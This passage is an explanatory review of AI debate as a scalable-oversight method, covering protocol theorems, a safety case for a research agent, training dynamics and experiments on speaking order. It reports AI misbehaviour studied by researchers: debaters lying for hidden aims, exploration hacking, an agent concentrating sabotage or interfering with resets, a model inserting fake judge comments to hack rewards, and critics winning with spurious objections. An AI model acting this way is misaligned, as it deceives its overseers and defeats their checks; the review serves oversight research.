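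Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers, 40 of 60, support the drug, when at most 30 do. She must have misdescribed at least ten of the 40. If Bob picks one of the 40 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie, even if he can't tell good papers from bad.

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the drug, a single false description could change the result. Checking one of the 50 at random would find it with probability 1/50. Bob can point out that the result is this sensitive to one error, and Alice then loses even if all 50 descriptions are true.

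Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to other ways of combining evidence. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims, and it is the ρ in the stability condition. If 40 of 60 papers support the conclusion, each of the 40 can have a weight of 1/10, for a total of 4. If 50 of 99 support it, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50.

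Bob picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice must then defend a false description of that paper with further subclaims, and Bob chooses again. After d levels, the judge checks a single claim. Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

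With ρ at 4 and three levels, Alice has at least a 1/64 chance of losing each debate over a false claim. An honest Alice never loses if she can find a stable breakdown and answer its subclaims, so one loss is enough to reject a claim. Running the debate 293 times would catch a false claim at least 99% of the time and require at most 293 human judgements. If every claim had 60 subclaims, checking all those at the lowest level would require 216,000 judgements.

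The saving disappears when every step is fragile. In the debate about primes, Alice's total is right only if the counts for both halves are right, so ρ is 2. After 20 levels, a Bob who chooses at random is guaranteed only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the mistake, which is no better than checking numbers at random. A Bob who can count the primes himself can still find it by choosing a half with a wrong count at each level.

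### Dominance and its price

Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice because she wins whatever Bob does when she is honest. Bob's prescribed strategy also works against every dishonest Alice, so he doesn't have to tailor it to her as the estimator did. Knowing which paper Alice had misdescribed would help Bob in a single run, but it adds very little after enough repetitions, because choosing at random then wins almost every time.

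The paper also proves that no other protocol can do much better without knowing more about how human judgement works. Suppose a checker can see Alice's whole argument and has help from an honest Bob, but can learn about human judgement only by asking for individual verdicts. If even the best breakdown has a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, the checker needs at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d verdicts to keep its error probability at or below e. For example, with a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels, it needs at least 63 verdicts to be 99% accurate.

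The proof places the errors where the checker is least likely to look. However the checker distributes its questions, there is a set of verdicts that would overturn the conclusion if changed. The probability that the checker examines any verdict in that set is at most the number of questions it asks divided by ρ^d.

Classical methods for checking proofs avoid similar limits by using the details of the computation being checked. Doing the same for human judgement would mean reading the "code" behind a person's verdicts, which the paper describes as implausible. The paper leaves open whether Bob could do better by using his own ability to solve problems, or whether some other assumption about human judgement would help.

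### Hidden aims and fixed roles

In this protocol, an honest Alice wins no matter what Bob wants. But this guarantee makes honesty her best choice only if she wants to win, and a private aim can make her prefer another outcome.

Suppose winning is worth 1 to Alice and a false verdict is worth an extra h. With ρ at 4 and three levels, Bob may catch a lie only once in 64 runs. In a single run, honesty gives her 1 and lying gives her 63/64 × (1 + h), so lying is better if h is above about 0.016. If the debate is run 293 times and Alice loses overall by losing any one run, lying is better only if h is above about 100. Repeating the debate therefore protects the judge from Alice's hidden aims as well as from bad luck.

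Repetition doesn't help if Bob wants the judge to be wrong. He can keep picking papers that he knows Alice described correctly, and every run will look like an honest win. He does this if a false verdict is worth more to him than winning, which takes a larger bonus than in the two-move debate because here he earns nothing when Alice's claim stands. These calculations extend the paper's model.

The designer could also remove Bob's aims from the protocol by replacing him with an ordinary program. His prescribed strategy is a calculation and a random draw, so a program could carry it out if Alice's rule for combining subclaims were explicit.

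*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) also avoids relying on an honest opponent. Its protocol checks a single AI system whose conclusion would still hold if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. After the system has worked out all of these judgements, the checker saves the system's state and asks for one of them, then restores that state and asks for another. The system doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adapt its answers to hide a contradiction. The checker compares a sample of the answers with real human judgements.

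In an experiment that used an image classifier in place of human judgement, the checker made a median of about 76 queries, while the largest computation involved 67 million. The method works only if designers can write out the computation as a fixed circuit, and it fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

Debate protocols also depend on the order of moves. Alice must describe all the papers before Bob picks one, because if she knew his choice in advance, she could describe that paper truthfully and lie about the rest. The debate must also continue until it reaches a claim the judge can check. If it stopped earlier, the judge would have to rule on untested claims, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

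### The case a developer would have to make

A theorem about a protocol is only one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the other parts in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, returns a research paper after perhaps 12 hours, and is then reset.

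| What the developer must defend | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the best equilibrium play | Debaters may avoid strategies that training would reward |
| Debaters who play this well are nearly always correct | Arguments may be unstable, or judges may make systematic errors |
| The error rate stays low during use | New situations may change the agent's behaviour |
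| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | The agent may coordinate its errors |

Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind but had no evidence that the relevant research questions have stable arguments. They hoped later protocols might not need stability, but the lower bound now rules this out for protocols that break claims down in this way and can only ask humans for verdicts. A developer might still find a more stable argument for the same conclusion.

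Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but debaters would learn to exploit systematic ones. The developer would also have to show that an AI model trained to imitate human judges does so faithfully and doesn't cooperate with the debaters. In prover-estimator debate, Alice can also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the final subclaim may not notice.

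To keep the error rate low, the developer would continue training the agent through debate while it is in use. This is acceptable only if a few mistakes can do little damage before the next update. The developer would therefore have to estimate how many bad actions sabotage would take to succeed, and show that the agent can't take that many between resets. A low average error rate isn't enough, since an agent could be reliable on most days and save its errors for a single day. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to spread a plan over several sessions, but the agent might interfere with the reset.

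Buhl and colleagues say that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques, and they call the first claim in the table a major gap. A debater with a hidden aim might never try a counterargument that would expose a lie, so training would never reward it, a problem they call exploration hacking. As one test, they suggest keeping Alice unchanged and training Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the original training hadn't missed a much better reply.

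## How debaters find their best responses

Buhl and colleagues' safety case starts from the claim that training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium play. A debater can find its best response by planning during a debate, revising its choice as others speak, or by adjusting its strategy over many debates in training.

### Planning within one debate

A debater that plans ahead goes through the same steps at each of its turns.

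1. Observe what the others have said and anything the protocol reveals about the order.
2. Update the probability of each type the other debaters could have, using Bayes' rule and an assumption about how each type behaves.
3. Update the probability of each way the debate could continue, including who speaks next and whether anyone does.
4. For each possible move, calculate the continuation value, which is the expected utility if later debaters also choose their best responses.
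5. Make the move with the highest value.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol commit to answers in that order in the answer-commitment model. Assume that λ is positive, every ε is very close to zero, and the debate has a 10% chance of ending after Bob commits. The same developer trained all three, using either a careful method that gives 80% of debaters a positive ε or a careless one that gives 20% of them one. The debaters consider both methods equally likely. This example extends Sornwanee's model.

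Bob's ε is positive, and Alice has just given the false answer. His ε is evidence that the developer used the careful method, so it raises Bob's probability that the developer did so from 50% to 80%. In the equilibrium considered here, Alice answers according to her own ε, so Bob infers from her false answer that her ε is negative. This lowers his probability back to 50%.

| What Bob takes into account | Chance that Carol's ε is positive | Bob's expected share for the truth | Bob's expected share for the falsehood |
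|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two methods | 50% | 0.325 | 0.35 |
| Also his own ε | 68% | 0.406 | 0.35 |
| Also Alice's lie | 50% | 0.325 | 0.35 |

If Bob tells the truth, he gets the whole reward if the debate ends and half of it if Carol speaks and has a positive ε. In the last row, his expected reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.325. If he joins the lie, he gets half the reward if the debate ends and a third if it continues, for an expected reward of 0.35. He therefore lies, although he would prefer the judge to be right. If he had planned before Alice spoke and never revised his plan, he would have exposed her.

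News about the turn order can change Bob's choice again. Suppose an unexpected notice that time is short raises the chance that the debate ends early to 20%. Telling the truth is now worth 0.4 to him and joining the lie 0.367, so he exposes Alice.

Bob's second step is the weakest because it depends on his assumption about Alice, although that assumption is correct here. In the original game, a second speaker with either sign of ε would copy Alice, so she gets the same share for either answer and chooses according to her ε. If Bob wrongly believed that she would lie whatever her ε was, he could infer nothing about Carol from her answer, and he would expose the lie. Debaters may have to learn from experience how others behave, and their opponents may be learning at the same time.

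### Best responses that go round in circles

In the debate about the two-volume inquiry, the honest debater wins if both discuss the same volume. Suppose both start with volume 1 and take turns switching to a best response against the other's current choice. The dishonest debater moves to volume 2, and the honest one follows. The dishonest debater then returns to volume 1 and the honest one follows, so after four switches they are back where they started. They wouldn't settle under a different order of updating either, because one of the two always has a reason to switch.

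In fictitious play, each debater counts how often its opponent has made each choice in all earlier rounds and chooses the best response to those frequencies. In this example, both debaters choose in the same round, start with volume 1 and pick volume 1 whenever the counts are tied.

| Debates so far | Honest debater's use of volume 1 | Dishonest debater's use of volume 1 | Honest debater's wins |
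|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 100 | 55% | 52% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 48.3% | 50.5% | 49.4% |
| 10,000 | 49.95% | 50.65% | 50.3% |

The honest debater wins the first debate, loses the next two, wins the next three, loses the next four, and so on. The runs grow longer, but each is a smaller share of the total, so the averages approach the equilibrium of one half. The averages also approach equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but not always in games where the players' interests partly overlap.

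The debaters' current choices never settle, however. From debate 9,871 to debate 10,000, both discuss volume 1 every time. If a developer stopped there and used the latest honest debater, it would always discuss volume 1, and a new opponent could beat it every time by discussing volume 2. To get the equilibrium strategy, the developer would have to pick at random from versions saved throughout training.

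Best-response dynamics can also settle on a bad answer. In one example, three debaters commit simultaneously, each with a small positive ε, and a coin toss decides each one's starting answer. A randomly chosen debater then switches to its best response, and the process repeats. All three end up telling the truth in 75% of runs and lying in the other 25%.

Half of these failures begin with three lies, where no debater gains by switching to the truth alone. The other half begin with two lies and one truth, and the truthful debater reconsiders first and joins the majority. If one of the liars reconsiders first instead, it switches to the truth, because it gets half the reward either way and prefers a correct verdict. The debaters have the same aims in both cases, so the different outcomes are due only to the order of updating.

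### Regret

Regret measures how much better a player could have done in the past. Let u(x, y) be a debater's payoff when it uses argument x and its opponent uses y, and let xₜ and yₜ be the arguments they used in debate t. After T debates, the debater's external regret is the largest value, over all fixed arguments k, of

Σₜ [u(k, yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ)].

External regret compares the debater's actual results with those it would have had by using the same argument every time. Internal regret measures how much it would have gained by replacing one argument with another wherever it used the first, with everything else unchanged.

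For example, suppose an honest debater wins 60 of 90 debates about a three-volume inquiry, and would have won at most 40 by discussing the same volume every time. It has no external regret. But suppose it discussed volume 1 in 30 of these debates and won 10 of them, and would have won 20 of the 30 by discussing volume 2 instead. Its internal regret is then at least 10, the number of wins it would have gained by replacing volume 1 with volume 2.

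A learning method has low regret if its average regret per debate approaches zero, whatever the opponent does. If both players in a zero-sum game have low external regret, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. For example, if each has an average regret of 0.01, neither could gain more than 0.02 by switching from its average strategy while the other keeps to its own.

The guarantee is weaker in other games. It can be described using a mediator who draws a combination of arguments from a known distribution and privately tells each debater which argument to use. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no debater can gain by disobeying after hearing its instruction, and a coarse correlated equilibrium if no debater can gain by committing to a fixed argument before hearing it. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* explains that low internal regret leads play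 towards correlated equilibria, while low external regret leads it towards coarse ones. The debaters need no actual mediator, because their shared history can coordinate them.

In the answer-commitment model with two debaters who commit simultaneously, a positive λ and an ε of −0.1, lying gives a debater at least 0.4 less utility than honesty, whatever the other does. A debater whose external regret is at most 100 after 10,000 debates can therefore have lied at most 250 times. Low regret also rules out the collusion described earlier, in which two debaters keep lying for fear of ending their cooperation, because regret is calculated with the opponent's past choices held fixed, which leaves out any retaliation.

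With three debaters, the debaters can meet the same standard even if the judge is wrong every time. Unanimous lying is an equilibrium, so debaters who always lie have no regret. Better learning methods can't fix this, because the debaters already respond optimally to one another.

### Too many arguments to list

Standard methods for reducing regret keep a score for every possible action. This is impossible in a debate, where the actions are all the texts a debater could write. If a response consists of n binary symbols, there are N = 2ⁿ possible responses, and n may be in the hundreds or thousands. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* studies how to keep regret low without going through all N responses.

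The paper assumes that a debater has an oracle, a procedure that finds the best response to a given history in a single step. A language model could approximate one by searching for a good reply. A pure oracle returns whatever would have done best against the opponent's past play, so it is predictable. In the two-volume debate, an opponent who knows that the honest debater uses a pure oracle can always choose the other volume and win every time. One of the two volumes would have won at least half of these debates, so the honest debater's regret is at least half the number of debates. An earlier result cited in the paper shows that in general no efficient method can achieve low regret with only a pure oracle.

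A smooth oracle adds a random amount to each action's past score before choosing the highest. With this oracle, an older method called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader has an expected external regret of order √(T ln N) after T debates with N possible responses, and it calls the oracle only once per debate. Because the regret depends on N only through its logarithm, the method can handle a very large number of responses. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses, and ignoring constant factors, the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 debates.

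Low internal regret alone is weak evidence of good play in such a large game. A debater that picks texts completely at random has almost none, because it uses each text so rarely that replacing one with another hardly changes its payoff. The paper therefore proposes an algorithm that keeps both internal and external regret low. The algorithm scores changes to the debater's behaviour rather than individual texts. With N texts, there are N² changes of the form "replace text i with text j" and N of the form "always use text k".

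In each round, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Ask the smooth oracle many times, with fresh noise each time, which change would have most improved past play.
2. Average the answers into one combined change.
3. Find a mixture of texts that the combined change leaves the same.
4. Choose a text from this mixture and record the result.

The third step works because a debater can't gain from a change that leaves its strategy unchanged. Finding the mixture is feasible because the combined change involves only the few texts the oracle returned, so the algorithm can ignore the rest.

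With probability at least 1 − δ, both kinds of regret are then of order √(T ln N). The method needs T log(T/δ) oracle calls per round. With 1,000 debates and δ = 0.01, that is about 11,500 calls in each debate, using natural logarithms. Earlier methods for reducing internal regret are far slower, because their computing time grows with N or N². But the theorem treats each oracle call as one step, even though finding the best change among all possible texts may be the hardest part of the problem.

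The paper also tests whether noise helps language models debate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, played both debaters and the judge on 100 of the easier questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Only the debaters could see the passage. One argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, over at most five rounds. After each round, the judge reported a probability for each answer, and these probabilities served as the debaters' rewards.

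In the control condition, the models always chose their most likely next word. One variation added random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the probabilities the debaters saw. Another made the debaters choose their words more randomly, and a third combined the two. All three produced more correct answers than the control. The combination did best, and its improvement was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.045). The judge also failed to answer in fewer cases (p = 0.035).

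This is weak support for the theory. The experiment compared several variations and outcomes, which makes a p-value just under 0.05 less convincing. It also did not train the debaters or measure their regret over repeated games. It added noise only to two displayed probabilities or to the choice of words, whereas the theory applies noise to every possible text. A little randomness may just have helped an old model avoid repeating itself.

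Another rough substitute for a best-response oracle is to generate several responses and keep the one that does best with the judge. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* on ten programming questions, choosing from up to 20 proposed solutions. Without a critic, this selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the critic's responses the same way brought small further gains that were not statistically significant.

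### Beliefs about other agents

With these methods, a debater responds to what opponents have done before. A debater with private information also has to act on beliefs about what the others know and will do. In *From Debate to Equilibrium*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) build this idea into a system called ECON (Efficient Coordination via Nash Equilibrium).

One language model, the coordinator, sends a short strategy to several other models, which answer the question without seeing one another's answers. The coordinator then combines their answers. Each answering model has a small additional network that turns its history into a belief about the situation and the other agents. Training adjusts these networks together and leaves the language models unchanged.

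ECON aims for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response on average, given its beliefs about the others' types, meaning their private histories of actions and observations. Each agent's action is its network's choice of two language model settings: how randomly the model picks words and how strongly it avoids repetition. In equilibrium, an agent can't gain by changing those settings, but it might still gain by writing a different answer.

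Xie and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round falls over time. The proof relies on the agents' errors shrinking in proportion to 1/√t by round t, which makes the sum of the errors grow in proportion to √T. For multi-agent methods that don't aim for an equilibrium, they say regret grows in proportion to T.

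According to the paper's abstract, ECON improves on existing systems that use several language models by an average of 11.2%. In the detailed results, however, 11.2% is its advantage over Tree of Thoughts, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning. Its advantage over rStar, which Xie and colleagues class as a multi-model system, is 6.4%. In a travel-planning test with GPT-4 Turbo, ECON's plans met all the requirements 9.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a three-round debate. On mathematics problems, ECON used 21.4% fewer tokens (the units of text that language models process) than three-round debate.

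When the agents exchanged their full answers, performance rose by only 1.1%, while token use rose by 42.4%. This suggests that agents with a common goal can often do without a transcript.

ECON rewards an agent for the quality of its answer, its contribution to the group and its agreement with the coordinator's final output. Unlike debaters with opposed aims, ECON's agents do not gain when another fails and have no reason to mislead each other about their types. Rewarding agreement could even be harmful in a debate, since it gives an agent a reason to support a false answer that it expects the coordinator to adopt.

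### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has an equilibrium with correct answers, but its theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary training can find it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play a version of this game and concluded that the equilibrium's incentives did not lead to behaviour the models could learn.

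Their debates also used QuALITY. Each debate started with the claim that a particular answer to a question about a long passage was correct. The prover and estimator then worked through subclaims, much as in the original protocol. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in place of the human judge, decided whether the last subclaim was true.

Both debaters started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is very small for a language model. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. After every iteration, the estimator learned to reduce the squared error of its probabilities. The prover changed only every fifth iteration, through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A penalty discouraged it from moving too far from the original model.

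Neither debater improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and a measure of its distance from the original model barely changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near one half throughout.

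Guan and Hou call these outcomes degenerate strategies and write in their abstract that the agents either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into equilibria that conveyed no information. The results fit the second description better, though "settled" may be too strong. A prover that has hardly changed hasn't learned to exploit the estimator, and an estimator that outputs "about one half" may not be able to interpret the passage.

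The paper attributes the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, which improves a model through many small adjustments to its parameters. It says insufficient scale alone does not explain the failure. But the limitations it lists include small models, limited computing power, shallow debates, unreliable verdicts and a lack of training in how to split claims. Any of these could have prevented learning, even in a game with ideal incentives.

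The experiment also changed the incentives. In the original protocol, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the amounts at stake grow each round, with weights of 1/16, 1/4 and 1 in the earlier drug example. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on the truth of the subclaims, and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers. This may be a sensible way to start training, but it means the results don't directly test the theorem's equilibrium.

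The prover barely moved in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that gradient training can't find the honest equilibrium. Showing that would require debaters that learn to respond to their rewards and still move away from the equilibrium or circle around it. The experiment does show that theoretically correct incentives aren't enough when the debaters can't yet split a claim sensibly or judge a subclaim. Guan and Hou suggest first checking how reliable the verdicts are, then training the estimator separately before training the two debaters together.

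### Training with a stronger model

A larger experiment had more success with a simpler game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both sides of debates about difficult mathematics problems. Alice proposed a solution, and Bob criticised it. A weaker model judged each debate eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge stayed fixed throughout training, which used no reference answers.

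When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. She learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 60% of the way through training she did this in almost every solution. When she trained with Bob, she did not learn to do this, and her accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, slightly above the 72.6% peak without him. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

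Kenton and colleagues tested whether the debaters were still learning by matching versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that, their results were fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycling. But the test only compared versions at most 5% of the training run apart, so it could have missed a slower cycle like the long runs in fictitious play. Alice's steady accuracy is some evidence against a harmful cycle.

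Training also overrode the prompts' instructions. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and at first he often did, but he stopped as he learned that conceding lowered his reward. In another version, Alice was instructed to give wrong answers, but she learned to ignore this and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. But a prompt instruction is a weak substitute for a private utility, and a debater with a more deeply learned aim might behave differently.

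In early experiments, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limiting him to 150 words prevented this, but also left him less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge.

In a similar experiment with a different model, training made proposed answers more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026, *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*). Kenton and colleagues point out that this model could already solve most of the problems before training, so it had less to learn about mathematics.

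Bob's difficulties were partly due to the judge. In a separate test with access to the correct answers, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

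## What experiments with language models show about speaking order

Researchers use the word "debate" for two activities, and the theory so far describes only one of them. In adversarial debate, each debater defends a side before a judge and gains by winning. In cooperative debate, often called multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The group's answer is usually the one that most models end up giving. There is no separate judge, and every model is instructed to answer correctly.

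Most experiments on speaking order use cooperative debate. They show how language models react to what others have said, but their agents have no reason to mislead anyone. All the studies described here used existing models without training them to debate, so any strategic behaviour would have to come from the models' general abilities.

### The second speaker's advantage before a judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared two formats of adversarial debate on 145 questions of morals or opinion, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a struggling student. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was a weaker Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In the simultaneous format, both debaters wrote their arguments after reading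 only the earlier rounds. In the sequential format, the second debater also read the first debater's argument from the current round, and it made the final argument of the debate.

Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, and each model opened half of them. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145, and chance would rarely shift that number by more than 17. In every pairing but one of the six, o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second debater won far more debates than chance would likely produce.

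This result agrees with the theory, in which a debater in a zero-sum game never does worse by hearing its opponent first. But the way the debaters got their sides could also explain it.

Before each sequential debate, the opener read a description of the judge's character and then chose which side to defend, leaving the other side to the second debater. Carro and colleagues had designed the description to conflict with the opener's own views. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might read that the judge was vindictive. Openers tended to choose the side the described judge would like, even when they had earlier taken the opposite view. But the actual judge never received the description and had instructions to be objective, so the openers were often adapting to preferences the judge didn't have.

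This probably put them at a disadvantage. The same study found that models were more persuasive when they argued for views they had expressed beforehand. The judge also tended to favour the same side of a question regardless of which debater defended it. In sequential debates, its verdicts on a question agreed 86% of the time on average.

Letting each model open once doesn't separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the chosen side. If both models choose the same unpopular side when they open, the second debater has the popular side both times. Suppose this happens on 30% of the questions, a figure invented for illustration, and the popular side then wins 86% of the time. Suppose also that the second debater wins half the debates on the other questions. Even if speaking order has no effect, the second debater would win 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 61% of debates. That is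 176 out of 290, well outside the range expected from chance.

The judge might also favour whichever argument it reads last. In the simultaneous debates, Carro and colleagues showed the judge the arguments in both orders and averaged the verdicts. The difference between the verdicts in the two orders would measure this bias directly, because neither debater had seen the other's latest argument.

The format affected some models more than others. On the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players, o3 scored 111 in simultaneous debates and 108 in sequential ones. GPT-4o fell from −35 to −60, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from −88 to −54. A gain of 35 points raises a debater's chance of beating a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 55%. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether either format made the judge more accurate.

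### Early speakers and late texts

In cooperative debate, speaking early can be an advantage. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) combined two copies of a weaker model with one stronger model. The three models answered in turn for four rounds, and each read everything said before its turn. The majority in the last round decided the group's answer. The strong model spoke either before or after both weak ones. Xu and colleagues tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions from four collections, covering algebra, graduate-level science and many other academic subjects.

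They also asked each model for an answer outside the debate. They used these answers to find the questions on which the strong and weak models initially disagreed and the group later adopted one of their two answers. The strong model's influence is the share of these questions on which the group adopted its answer.

| | Strong model first | Strong model last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's influence | 79.8% | 58.8% |
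| Group's accuracy on all questions | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Working alone, the strong models averaged 62.3% and the weak ones 41.3%, so the group did better than its best member in both orders. The order mattered most on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. On these questions, when the strong model spoke last, its influence fell from 81% to 45% and the group's accuracy from 54.0% to 49.3%.

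One question was about what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel or gear to a shaft. When asked alone, the strong model correctly answered that it was the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, both weak copies first answered that it was the thickness of the key. The strong model immediately agreed and never mentioned its own answer, so the other two could not consider it.

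Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but their comparison changes both when the strong model speaks and how many opposing answers it has read by then. When it speaks last, it has just read two answers from the weaker side, which usually agree because they come from copies of one model. When it speaks first, the next speaker has read only one answer. The strong model may therefore lose influence because it is outnumbered when it first speaks. Placing it between the two weak copies would help separate these causes, since it would then have read only one opposing answer.

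The order effect was smaller when the strong model was much better than the weak ones. For each extra percentage point between their solo accuracies, the influence lost by speaking last shrank by about 0.4 points. The loss of group accuracy didn't change significantly with this gap.

Xu and colleagues then tried to help strong models that spoke last by telling them to be disagreeable, which meant challenging flaws in the others' reasoning and keeping their own answers unless they saw strong evidence against them. This raised the strong models' influence to 68.4% and the group's accuracy to 68.1%, recovering about 70% of the accuracy lost when they spoke last. Telling them to accommodate the others lowered the group's accuracy by 5.1 points.

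Giving the strong model more influence did not always make the group more accurate. When the strong model was disagreeable and the weak ones were told to be agreeable, its influence rose further, to 71.4%, but the group's accuracy dropped to 67.2%. The weak models sometimes had something useful to add, which a group would lose if it always deferred to its strongest member.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, seem to find the opposite, that later positions have more influence, but their agents didn't speak in turn. Ten copies of a model first answered a question independently, then each read the others' answers in a list and gave a revised answer. Zhang and colleagues changed only the order of the list. In the arrangement they call Truth Last, the correct answers came at the end.

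| Model | Task | Ordinary debate | Truth Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Logical deduction | 41.2% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Geometric shapes | 25.2% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Geometric shapes | 65.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Logical deduction | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mathematics | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The largest gain in the full results is 24.4 points, slightly more than the 22% in the paper's abstract. Small models gained the most, and some stronger models gained nothing on certain tasks.

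Truth Last can't be used when the answer is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues instead had an agent with the most widely shared answer speak last. This improved on ordinary debate in 24 of 27 combinations of model and task, but by less than four points in all but three of them. For Qwen2.5-3B on logical deduction, it reached 50%, compared with 54% for taking the most common of several independent answers.

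Late answers had more influence even when they were wrong. In a separate test on three questions, Zhang and colleagues gave two small models up to 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to read. With 40 on each side, the models tended to follow whichever side came second. After 40 answers for one side, 20 for the other could change the result by 50%.

The two studies are compatible. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, every agent wrote its first answer before anyone influenced it, so moving that answer down the list changed only how a reader weighed it. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, an early answer could change what later agents wrote. The strong model never wrote down its answer about the shaft, so that answer couldn't benefit from a late position in the transcript.

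An agent's own earlier answer also matters. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found this in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, using 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had at most four rounds to agree on who was to blame. They answered either in parallel, without seeing each other's answers from the same round, or in turn.

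When pairs of models answered in parallel, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini. In those debates, Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of dilemmas and Gemini in 41.2%. When Claude and Gemini debated each other, each changed its verdict about a third of the time.

When the models answered in turn, however, GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed strongly to verdicts already given, and Claude did so less. GPT-4.1 could thus be the least likely to change its verdict in one format and among the most likely to conform in the other. Sachdeva and van Nuenen separate these tendencies with a statistical model. It estimates inertia, which is how much a model's previous verdict raises the probability that it will repeat that verdict, and conformity, which is how much each matching verdict from others raises that probability. A model that speaks second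 in the first round has no earlier verdict of its own to repeat.

The speaking order can therefore affect who gets the blame. In the first parallel round, GPT-4.1 cleared the person telling the story in 79% to 85% of dilemmas, compared with about 51% for Gemini. If later speakers follow the first, the verdict will tend to reflect the first speaker's standard. The dilemmas had no correct verdicts, so the experiment can't show which format gives better judgments.

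These findings offer some support for asking agents to commit to an answer before they read anyone else's, which would at least record what each agent thought on its own. But agents tend to stick with their first answers whether they are right or wrong, and those who first answer independently can still be misled afterwards.

### Conformity or a best response?

In the answer-commitment model, copying an earlier answer can be a best response even for a debater who already knows the truth, because it earns a share of the reward. An observer who saw only the answers couldn't tell such a debater from an agent that simply likes to agree.

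The cooperative experiments offered no such reward for joining a majority. Their agents could still have had a good reason to copy, since another agent's answer is evidence about a question they might have got wrong. Economists call this social learning. Testing whether social learning explains the changes requires checking whether agents who change their answers become more accurate.

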